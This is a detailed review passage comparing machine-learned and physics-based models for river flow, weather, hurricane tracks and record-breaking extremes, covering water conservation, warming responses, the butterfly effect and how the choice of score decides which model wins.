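Nearing and colleagues concluded from the 2019 result that hydrologists could have derived a theory of whole basins from existing data but failed to do so. Hydrologists had offered two main explanations for lacking such a theory. One was "uniqueness of place", the idea that every basin is so different that few general patterns exist. The other was that they did not have enough data to find the patterns. But a network trained in other basins had beaten models calibrated to the basins being tested, so basins must share patterns and the existing data must be enough to reveal them.

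They also reject the common complaint that hydrological models transfer badly because they have too many parameters, since LSTMs have several orders of magnitude more and transfer better. LSTMs improve when trained on many basins, while traditional models do best when calibrated on one. They attribute the poor transfer to "bad theory", meaning that the structure built into traditional models prevents those models from using the information in the data.

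The network's internal states are some evidence that it learned real hydrology. Although Kratzert's team trained it only to predict flow, some states tracked snow cover and soil water. The snow-related states responded to the inputs only when the temperature was below freezing. Another version of the network compared the 531 basins for similarity along 256 dimensions, and vegetation and seasonality influenced the comparison most.

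A network can find useful patterns even if no compact theory exists, since a relationship spread over many thousands of parameters may have no short form. Nearing and colleagues describe translating these patterns into human terms as work still to be done. They also acknowledge that SAC-SMA still predicts better than the network in some basins. Kratzert's team could not find any measured characteristic that explained which ones.

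The evidence also doesn't fully support blaming the theory. SAC-SMA was calibrated on one river at a time, whereas the LSTM was trained on hundreds of rivers and a description of each, so the models differ in data as well as structure. Hybrid models help separate the two effects. In the hybrid described in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns*, an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV, an older conceptual model, and HBV's stores then calculate the flow. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) reports mixed results for hybrids and other physically constrained networks, with some less accurate than an ordinary LSTM and others benefiting from the added physics. If the stores were the main problem, keeping them should never help. Part of the problem was probably that calibrating each basin alone left out all the information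 available from other basins.

### Networks that must conserve water

The hydrologist Keith Beven proposed another explanation in 2020. Rain gauges miss some rain, and groundwater can cross a basin's boundary unmeasured, so measured inflow and outflow often don't balance. A model that must conserve water cannot match such data exactly, but an LSTM can learn to correct for these errors.

Frame and colleagues tested this with a mass-conserving LSTM, whose states are amounts of water. Its gates can only divide the water among states or send it to the river. Some states collect water that never reaches the river, representing evaporation and other losses. The researchers trained and tested the models with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. Daymet's totals are higher in much of the eastern United States, and are probably too high there.

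| Median NSE | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet rainfall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS rainfall | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The constraint barely reduced the network's accuracy by this measure, and the constrained network was still much more accurate than SAC-SMA, which also conserves water. With NLDAS rainfall, it had a higher KGE than the ordinary LSTM in slightly more than half of the basins. Beven was right that networks can learn the errors in the data. SAC-SMA predicted too much water in the east when it used Daymet, while both networks largely corrected for the excess and did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. But Frame and colleagues conclude that having to conserve water with flawed data explains only a small part of SAC-SMA's lower accuracy.

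The share of the gap between the LSTM and SAC-SMA that comes from conserving water depends on the score. Mutual information measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the observed flow. Over all the basins together, with Daymet rainfall, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the constrained version and 0.33 for SAC-SMA. By that measure, conserving water accounts for about 40% of the gap. The constraint is also fairly loose, because the network cannot create water but can send any surplus to the states for losses. It can therefore easily compensate for a dataset that overstates rainfall.

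Whether a model conserves water is still worth checking separately, because a model with a serious leak can get a high NSE, the usual score. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two conceptual models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and had an NSE of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its incoming water to a hidden sink and still scored 0.93. A widely cited guideline counts anything above 0.75 as very good.

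Their benchmark therefore changes one condition at a time and checks whether a model responds as physics requires. The seven learned or hybrid models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and 22 traditional models passed 76%. Traditional models also had some basic faults. When a test removed 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models scored on it showed no change anywhere in their water budgets.

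Li and colleagues also tested a released LSTM from the same line as Google's flood model. It outputs only flow, so 11 of the 37 tests applied, and it failed six. In one failed test, they enlarged the biggest storm in steps up to ten times its size. Only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain reached the river, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. These results do not show how the full Google system would perform in a real flood. The basin and its weather were invented, and the researchers had to fill in some of the network's usual inputs with averages or estimates, so some failures may have occurred because the inputs differed from the training data.

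Five versions of a mass-conserving network, saved at different stages of training, all balanced their water budgets almost perfectly. Each still failed between two and six other tests, so balancing the budget does not ensure that a network sends water to the right place. In one version, making a basin wetter before a storm reduced the runoff the network predicted from that storm.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

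Past flow records cannot directly test a prediction for a climate that has not yet occurred. As a simpler check, in 2022 Wi and Steinschneider trained an LSTM on 15 Californian basins, then raised temperatures by up to 4°C and left rainfall unchanged. Warmer air should evaporate more water and leave less for the river, except where melting glaciers add to the flow for a time. Three traditional models predicted less water in every basin. The LSTM predicted more water in six basins, even though it was more accurate than the traditional models on held-out historical data.

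Training on a wider range of basins helped. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the country made this kind of prediction in only 27 of them, some of which contain glaciers. Its training data included basins that were already warm, which provided some evidence of how a cool basin might behave after warming. Adding evaporation estimates from a traditional model as an input helped less consistently. Estimates from SAC-SMA removed the unexpected increases in California, but those from the other two models did not.

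Two years later, Wi and Steinschneider looked more closely at the inputs, including potential evapotranspiration (PET), the water that the air could draw from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited. Some formulas estimate PET from temperature alone, which works well for the past because hot periods usually have strong sunshine. Under climate warming, these formulas overestimate the increase in PET because sunshine does not rise with temperature. Formulas based on the energy available at the surface give a smaller and more realistic increase.

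Researchers trained three networks and three conceptual models on basins around the Great Lakes, using both temperature-based and energy-based estimates of potential evapotranspiration (PET), and then simulated 4°C of warming. The conceptual models predicted median declines in flow of 17–25% with temperature-based PET and 6–9% with energy-based PET. The ordinary LSTM predicted a 20% decline even with energy-based PET, the better estimate. Temperature and PET had risen and fallen together in its training data, which made their effects hard to separate, and it apparently treated temperature itself as the cause of water loss. The national LSTM, which does not use PET, predicted a 25% decline.

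The Californian LSTM had erred in the opposite direction. In the LSTM that Li and colleagues tested, flow always fell with warming, but in three of five trials it fell by less than the benchmark's minimum. These networks had different training data and inputs, so their errors need not agree. Still, accuracy on past flow is evidently a poor guide to how an LSTM will respond to warming.

PET directly controls evaporation in the conceptual models, so they were bound to respond to a change in it, and their agreement is not independent evidence that 6–9% is correct. The main evidence against the LSTM is separate research showing that temperature-based formulas exaggerate future evaporation.

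The mass-conserving LSTM also gave similar declines with both kinds of PET, because its design did not constrain how much water it lost. Wi and Steinschneider then built a version that also respects the physical relationship between PET and evaporation. This version responded to the two kinds of PET much as the conceptual models did, because the added physics supplied a distinction that the historical data could not. Like the other two networks, it still predicted measured flow substantially better than any of the conceptual models.

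## Weather and hurricane forecasts: learned models against the equations of the atmosphere

Meteorologists, unlike hydrologists, have good equations for what they forecast, and they have solved them on computers since the 1950s. But neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures, though most contain no equations of motion. The networks still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for the starting point of each forecast.

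### Solving the equations on a grid

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point. Newton's second law then gives the rate at which the wind changes. For the eastward wind u, it is

du/dt = fv − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + F,

where v is the northward wind, p the pressure, ρ the density of the air and F friction. The factor f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation and depends on latitude. Other equations conserve mass, energy and water. The computer works out all the rates of change, moves the whole state forward by a short time step and repeats. For *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran the German model ICON with steps of 144 seconds on an 80 km grid and 4.5 seconds on a 2.5 km grid. A ten-day forecast at those settings takes 6,000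 steps or 192,000.

In large weather systems outside the tropics, the first two terms on the right nearly cancel, so the wind blows along lines of equal pressure instead of straight into the low. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. If the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa (about 5.5 km up) rises by 100 m over 1,000 km, the balanced wind at 43° latitude is about 10 m/s.

Clouds and turbulence are mostly too small for the grid to resolve, so modellers represent them with fitted formulas like those described earlier for climate models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call these formulas the leading source of structural uncertainty in physics-based models.

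A forecast also needs a starting state, and weather stations, balloons and satellites don't measure every quantity at every grid point. Forecasting centres fill the gaps with data assimilation, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the forecast temperature at one grid point is 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C with a typical error of 2°C. Weighting each value by the inverse square of its error gives 10.6°C. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to decades of past observations. The most widely used one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and describes the global atmosphere hourly on a grid of about 31 km.

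Because the starting state of the atmosphere is never known exactly, centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF's main physics-based ensemble has 50 members. Where the members stay close together, the forecast is more certain.

### Learning the next state

A learned weather model replaces thousands of small steps with a few large ones. Pangu-Weather, a 2023 model from the Chinese company Huawei, describes the atmosphere by five quantities at each of 13 pressure levels and four more at the surface. On its 0.25° grid, that comes to about 70 million numbers. A network takes in the whole state x and calculates a later one:

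x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

During training, the developers give the network pairs of ERA5 states that are, say, 24 hours apart, and adjust its parameters to reduce the average error in its prediction of the second state. To forecast further ahead, they feed the output back in as the next input. Errors build up with each pass, so Huawei trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, with about 256 million parameters in total. A 32-hour forecast uses the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, puts the speed advantage over conventional forecasting at around ten thousand times.

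Learned weather models therefore depend on physics in two ways. They are trained on ERA5, which is partly the output of a physics-based model, and in daily use they normally start from a state that a physics-based system has assembled. The network that learned crystal energies from DFT also relied on physics for its training data. When a learned weather model beats a physics-based one, it does better at the step from one state to the next, so the result doesn't show that data can replace physics altogether.

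Some newer models are designed to work without either. In slides from GEWEX (2025), an international research programme on energy and water, the answer to whether machine learning can do data assimilation is "Almost". The slides cite a 2024 network by Alexe and colleagues that is trained on observations and starts its forecasts directly from them. They also quote Christian Lessig of ECMWF, who thinks forecasters may eventually not need data assimilation.

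### The 2025 hurricane season

Scoring a learned model against ERA5 may give it an advantage, because any bias in ERA5 is also in the model's training data. Hurricane forecasts allow a cleaner test, because they can be scored against the "best track", a record of each storm's position and strength that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compiles after reviewing the observations. The forecasts were issued before the storm reached those positions, so the best track cannot have been in the training data.

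NHC measures track error as the distance between the forecast and best-track positions. In the centre's *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues define skill as

skill (%) = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b that of a baseline. The baseline uses only the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official five-day forecasts were off by 162 nautical miles (300 km) on average and the baseline by 438.5, a skill of 63%.

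The next table compares forecasts for identical cases, leaving out the first two storms because Google DeepMind's model was not yet available.

| Average track error, Atlantic 2025 (nautical miles) | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind, ensemble mean | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| European physics-based model, single run | 38 | 65 | 103 | 126 | 175 |
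| US GFS, single run | 46 | 79 | 129 | 221 | 362 |
| US GFS, ensemble mean | 40 | 68 | 100 | 146 | 192 |
| Baseline | 89 | 191 | 294 | 377 | 429 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is an understatement at 72 hours, where the model's error was 18% smaller. NHC's forecasters had begun to consult learned models during the season, so the official forecast was not an independent competitor.

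Preliminary figures in the press had made DeepMind's advantage look much larger. They gave five-day track errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. The final figures are close to these, but they compare the mean of a DeepMind ensemble with a single GFS run. Averaging helps any model, because departures to the left and right of the true track partly cancel. If the real storm behaves like one more member of a large ensemble, a single run has twice the expected squared error of the mean, and so a typical error about 41% larger, even when the models are equally good.

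The five-day error of DeepMind's ensemble mean was only 10% smaller than that of the GFS ensemble mean. The single GFS run did much worse than the GFS ensemble mean, by more than averaging would normally explain, but with only 59 forecasts from a handful of storms, a few bad forecasts can change the average error a lot. The European model, which is also physics-based, did better than the GFS, and the five-day error of its single run came within two nautical miles of DeepMind's.

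It is much harder to attribute DeepMind's lead at two and three days to averaging. At three days its error was 34% smaller than the GFS ensemble mean's. If averaging had helped the European model as much as it helped the GFS at that range, the European error would have been about 80 nautical miles, still well above DeepMind's 67. For a forecaster who only wants the best available track, the source of the lead doesn't matter, and the ensemble mean is the right choice.

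In the eastern Pacific, the learned model's lead was larger and lasted longer. Its five-day error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast, 136 for the European single run and 165 for the GFS ensemble mean, though the sample was only 49 forecasts. The GFS single run's error was 159, slightly lower than its ensemble mean's, so averaging does not always reduce error in a single season.

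### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

The early results for 2026 look similar. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison, and beat the official forecast by up to 30% at five days. The comparison did not include the European models. No Atlantic hurricane had formed by then, so the Atlantic part of the sample contained only weaker storms.

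DeepMind's lead over the official forecast may partly reflect the forecasters' choice to change their forecast gradually when the models' predictions shift sharply. They do this because evacuation plans depend on the forecast, and Lowry notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy to keep it steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but its early predictions shifted far more than the official forecast.

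Isaias, the Atlantic's first hurricane of the season, reached Destin in the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 storm in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison by the company HurriLab, which avoids the problem with the GFS figures by comparing ensembles with ensembles. DeepMind's ensemble ranked first, followed by the European and American learned ensembles. The two physics-based ensembles ranked last, predicting landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late.

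This is good evidence that the advantage is not limited to DeepMind, since ECMWF and the US weather agency each run both kinds of model. But the evidence comes from only one storm, and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the introduction of learned models at NHC. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he warned against judging a model by a single success or failure and said traditional models had done better in some cases.

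Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which announced the model's open release, says the forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The 2025 Atlantic figures support this at medium range, where DeepMind's three-day error was about the same as the two-day error of the European run and of the GFS ensemble mean. By five days, its advantage over the European run had disappeared.

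### Predicting a hurricane's strength

A hurricane's track depends mostly on the broad winds that steer it, which a 31 km reanalysis represents well. Its strength depends on the storm's core, where the wind can change greatly over a few tens of kilometres, too short a distance for the reanalysis to capture well. A network trained only on reanalysis therefore learns from hurricanes that are weaker than the real ones.

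Lowry reports that in 2025 the European learned model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's model and better than the conventional European model, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple climatological baseline. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that adjusts the finished forecast. It cut the intensity error by a factor of three when applied retrospectively to the 2025 forecasts. So far it works only for the single-run version of the model, not for the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer.

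A coarse grid causes the same problem in physical models. NHC found little or no intensity skill in the conventional European model in 2025. Its average intensity error at two days was 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the baseline, 12.3 for DeepMind's model and 13.1 for the official forecast. DeepMind trained its hurricane model on records of observed storms as well as on reanalysis, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of the European learned model.

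Human forecasters at NHC still predicted the intensity of Hurricane Melissa, the season's worst storm, with smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead, Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days before Melissa struck Jamaica, when its winds were only 40 knots, NHC predicted that they would reach 125 knots. DeepMind predicted the storm's track as well as the official forecast or slightly better.

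### Disturbing an idealized atmosphere

A model could predict hurricane tracks well by matching patterns, without having learned anything general about how air moves. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather had learned more than patterns by giving it situations unlike any in its training data. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than any real day, and subtracted the change that the network would make to it in one step. This kept the average state fixed, so any change came from a disturbance they had added.

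Disturbances in the network's forecasts spread outwards at realistic speeds. Researchers had expected the network to respond all over the globe at once, since nothing in its training prevented this.

One experiment tested geostrophic balance. The researchers lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 m in one region without adding a matching wind. After an hour, air was moving into the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 m/s and turned to the right, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. By six hours, it blew nearly parallel to the height contours, and the low had partly filled, to 58 m below normal. When the disturbance was on the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the winds turned more slowly.

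In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in summer. Only those more than about 5 hPa deep grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that had previously undergone rapid intensification died out. The other two experiments, with steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance on the North Pacific jet stream, also produced the wave patterns and storms known from theory and observation.

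These results are strong evidence that the learned models do more than simple pattern matching, but they are mostly qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not repeat them in a physics-based model, so a response could have the right shape but the wrong size.

### Why early learned forecasts were too smooth

Bonavita, of ECMWF, was less impressed by ordinary Pangu-Weather forecasts. They had too little energy in features smaller than about 500–700 km, although the model's grid spacing is about 28 km. For Typhoon Doksuri in 2023, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa five and a half days ahead, while ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa. The true value was 944 hPa. Pangu-Weather's winds also weakened over the course of the forecast, and the part not in geostrophic balance weakened too much relative to the rest. The published version,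 *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), extends the criticism to two other learned models, FourCastNet and GraphCast.

The usual explanation is that training favors cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hPa at one of three places, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the full storm at one of them has no error a third of the time. Otherwise its total error is 80 hPa, 40 for the false storm and 40 for the missed one, so the average is 53. A forecast of no storm always has an error of 40. A network trained to minimize average absolute error, as Pangu-Weather was, will therefore leave the storm out. With squared errors, the best forecast is a faint storm at all three places. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues argue more generally, in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, that an ideal model trained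 this way predicts the average of the possible outcomes, in which unpredictable detail cancels.

Bonavita found that this explanation is incomplete. After 12 hours, when the weather is still largely predictable, Pangu-Weather's forecast was already much smoother than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. After five days, it was less smooth than that average at the scale of ordinary weather systems. But he attributes part of the model's lead on standard accuracy scores to the smoothing, so the choice of score matters, especially for extreme weather.

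Newer models avoid the problem by producing ensembles. Their training rewards a set of forecasts that covers the range of outcomes, so in the example above each forecast can contain a full-strength storm in a different place. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four such models on one starting date in June 2021. The three purely learned models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest, had too little energy at intermediate scales.

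In the atmosphere, the net transfer of energy is from smaller features to larger ones. The hybrid model, NeuralGCM-ENS, reproduced this transfer, but the three purely learned models did not, even though their totals looked right. Ensemble training may also make a model less stable in very long runs. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that ECMWF's probabilistic model stopped producing a realistic seasonal cycle after 35 to 158 days, depending on the quantity, and became unstable sooner than the single-forecast version. These problems appear too late to affect a two-week forecast, but they could affect a climate simulation.

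### The missing butterfly effect

At the size of today's errors, small errors in a forecast's starting state double in about a day. In physics-based models, tiny initial errors grow much faster, first in thunderstorms and then spreading to larger scales, so beyond a certain point better observations hardly help. If the doubling time were instead constant, each halving of the initial error would add another day of useful forecast, without limit. The faster growth of tiny errors is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits useful forecasts to around two weeks.

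Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect at all. Their 2026 study tested six learned models, including a version of NeuralGCM, with disturbances a thousandth the size of ECMWF's estimated starting errors. They measured the ensemble's spread by the variance of its winds, which grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours in the highest-resolution ICON simulation, mainly where it was raining.

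No learned model reproduced this consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed only the slow growth, which would make the weather predictable indefinitely. Some others showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

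Chen and colleagues also conclude that the newer ensemble models fail to reproduce the fast early growth, but their evidence at small scales is weaker. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of their four models began with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, so their spread had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM-ENS started with a small enough spread to test this, and its spread did not grow as it should.

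Researchers disagree about the cause. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) suggests that Pangu-Weather's internal representation is too small to hold fine random disturbances and filters them out. Selz and Craig suspect the training data, because models with very different designs all failed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that idea on a small artificial system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on records of the system that varied in completeness. The networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals had no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the shortest interval had something very similar to one, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

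This may explain why learned models forecast so well. ERA5 leaves out individual clouds, so a network trained on it learns their average effect on the large-scale flow without simulating them, and avoids the fast-growing errors that simulating them would introduce. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this explains the learned models' whole lead over physics-based models. That lead also depends on how good the fitted cloud formulas are.

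The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather itself. Forecasts made with only its 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, and small disturbances grew slowly. With only the 1-hour network, disturbances grew much more like they do in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for just 2.0 days. This second result is weaker evidence because the 1-hour network runs 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up.

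All these tests use another model as the reference, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change. Selz and Craig still trust the physics-based answer more on this question, because the learned models contradict one another and their fast error growth depends on which computer chip runs them. They see no sign so far that this fault harms everyday forecasts. By an earlier estimate they cite, errors in the starting state would have to shrink to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect became the main source of error growth.

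## Record-breaking weather: how the choice of score decides the winner

Accuracy scores average over mostly ordinary days, but people need warnings most when the weather goes beyond anything on record. There is good reason to expect physics-based models to do better in such weather. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues note in *Beyond the record* (2026), the equations of atmospheric motion have "no special boundary at a historical record". A model that solves them does the same calculation at 45°C as at 25°C. A learned model is fitted to only a few decades of past weather, and the relationships it learns may not hold outside that range.

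Two groups tested this argument on global data in 2026 and came to opposite conclusions. One found in April that the leading physics-based forecast beat learned models on record heat, cold and wind. The other found in October that learned models beat the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat. The groups compared different kinds of forecast and scored them differently, so their data conflict less than their conclusions.

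### Record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data for 1979–2017, the years used to train most of the models. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month at each land grid point outside Antarctica, and counted every case in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond one of these limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Fewer than one in a thousand of the cases they checked was a heat record. Many of the heat records were not heatwaves in the everyday sense, since an unusually mild January day also counts. A single hot spell can also set records at many neighbouring points.

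The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each of which issues a single forecast. The physics-based forecast was HRES, the single high-resolution run of ECMWF's model. Over all cases in 2020, the learned models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all forecast ranges, and GraphCast and FuXi mostly predicted temperature better too. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest error at almost every range. Its lead was largest in short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

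The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error grew much less, and for cold records it hardly grew at all. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

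### The forecaster's dilemma

These errors came only from cases in which a record was broken. Scoring only those cases rewards forecasts that exaggerate, though it seems a natural way to test forecasts of records. Models trained on squared error to give a single forecast tend to predict close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than record-breaking weather.

Suppose the July record at some place is 40°C. On ten days with the same outlook, the temperature reaches 42°C on two days and 37°C on the other eight, and nobody can tell in advance which two. The average is 38°C, so a model trained to minimize squared error predicts 38°C every day. A second model chooses between 42°C and 37°C by tossing a coin, and a third predicts 42°C every day.

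| Forecast | Mean squared error, all ten days | Mean squared error, two record days |
|---|---|---|
| 38°C every day | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 37°C or 42°C by coin toss (on average) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 42°C every day | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Over all ten days, 38°C is the best of these forecasts. On the record days alone, the ranking reverses. The coin beats the average despite containing no information about the weather, and the forecast of 42°C every day is perfect. A forecaster judged only on the disasters that happened does best by predicting disaster every time, a problem that Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

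Selecting cases in this way can also produce an error that grows with the size of the record. A forecast of 38°C is 3°C too low on a day that reaches 41°C and 5°C too low on a day that reaches 43°C, even if 38°C was the correct average. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given outlook, raising the cut-off for an "extreme" makes an ideal average forecast look more biased or leaves its apparent bias unchanged. So the growing error that Zhang's team found does not by itself establish a cap.

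But the dilemma does not by itself explain why HRES won. A model that predicted 42°C with the correct frequency, two days in ten, but on random days would average a squared error of 20 on the record days, worse than the steady forecast's 16. To win on observed records, HRES must predict records too often, benefit from the data used as the truth, or capture something about records that the learned models miss.

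Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two checks that count false alarms. In one, they compared the models on both the share of records each predicted and the share of its record forecasts that came true. In the other, they scored HRES and an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on both checks, so its advantage is not due only to how they selected the cases.

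### Two versions of the truth

These tests treat a reconstruction of the weather as the truth, and the result can depend on which reconstruction the researchers use. Zhang's team scored the learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against the HRES analysis, the atmospheric state that HRES starts from. This is standard practice because each model tends to share the biases of its own data. The team also scored HRES and operational versions of two learned models against the HRES analysis, and HRES still scored better on record-breaking weather.

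Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored every model's 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, first against ERA5 and then against the HRES analysis. The table gives the root mean square error of two-day forecasts. Both comparisons use the same events, the records that occurred in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
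|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, changing only the reference reverses which model wins. The same reversal occurs for cold records and for temperature on all days, so it is not specific to extremes. For heat records, it also persists when the test includes only cases where both HRES and a learned model predicted a record, as in Zhang's second check.

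Wind is the strongest part of Zhang's argument, because HRES has the smallest wind error against either reference. But the result depends on how the cases are selected. In cases where HRES and a learned model both predicted a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5.

### Misses and false alarms

In October, Zhang and Lerch published *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* with two other researchers (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They compared HRES with operational versions of three learned models on forecasts for 2022, from one to ten days ahead, and used the HRES analysis as the truth for all four. The next table converts their error rates into counts per 100 records that occurred.

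| Model | Heat records caught | False heat alarms | Cold records caught | False cold alarms | Wind records caught | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES correctly predicted the most records of every kind and raised the most false alarms. It predicted about one and a half heat records for each one that occurred, so a test on observed heat records gives it an unfair advantage. It predicted roughly the right number of cold and wind records, so exaggeration is a much weaker explanation for its lead on those. For cold, the choice of reference may explain the lead. For wind, the learned models probably do miss something, possibly fine detail, because HRES has a grid of about 9 km and can represent sharper wind peaks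 than the 31 km reanalysis used to train them.

Biegert and colleagues then scored the same forecasts in several ways. HRES was generally best when they counted only observed records. When they used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer ranges, and Aurora was usually best. But this score is also biased, because it favours cautious models. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C gets a penalty of 12.

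Another method first converts each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened after forecasts of a similar size, so a consistent tendency to predict too many or too few records no longer matters. On this score, no model led throughout. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about when records would occur, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 2020 forecasts, and learned models scored better in most settings, including for records. Both papers fit the conversion to the same data they use for scoring, so their results describe how useful the forecasts could be after an ideal correction.

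Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the user. Suppose that protecting against record heat costs a fixed amount and always prevents the loss. For every 100 records, someone who follows HRES pays for protection 152 times and suffers 47 losses, while someone who follows Aurora pays 38 times and suffers 73 losses. HRES is the better guide if protection costs less than about 23% of the loss, and Aurora if it costs more. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an economic study of extreme temperatures and winds, in which HRES was worth more where protection was cheap and ECMWF's learned model where it was expensive.

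### Ensembles against ensembles

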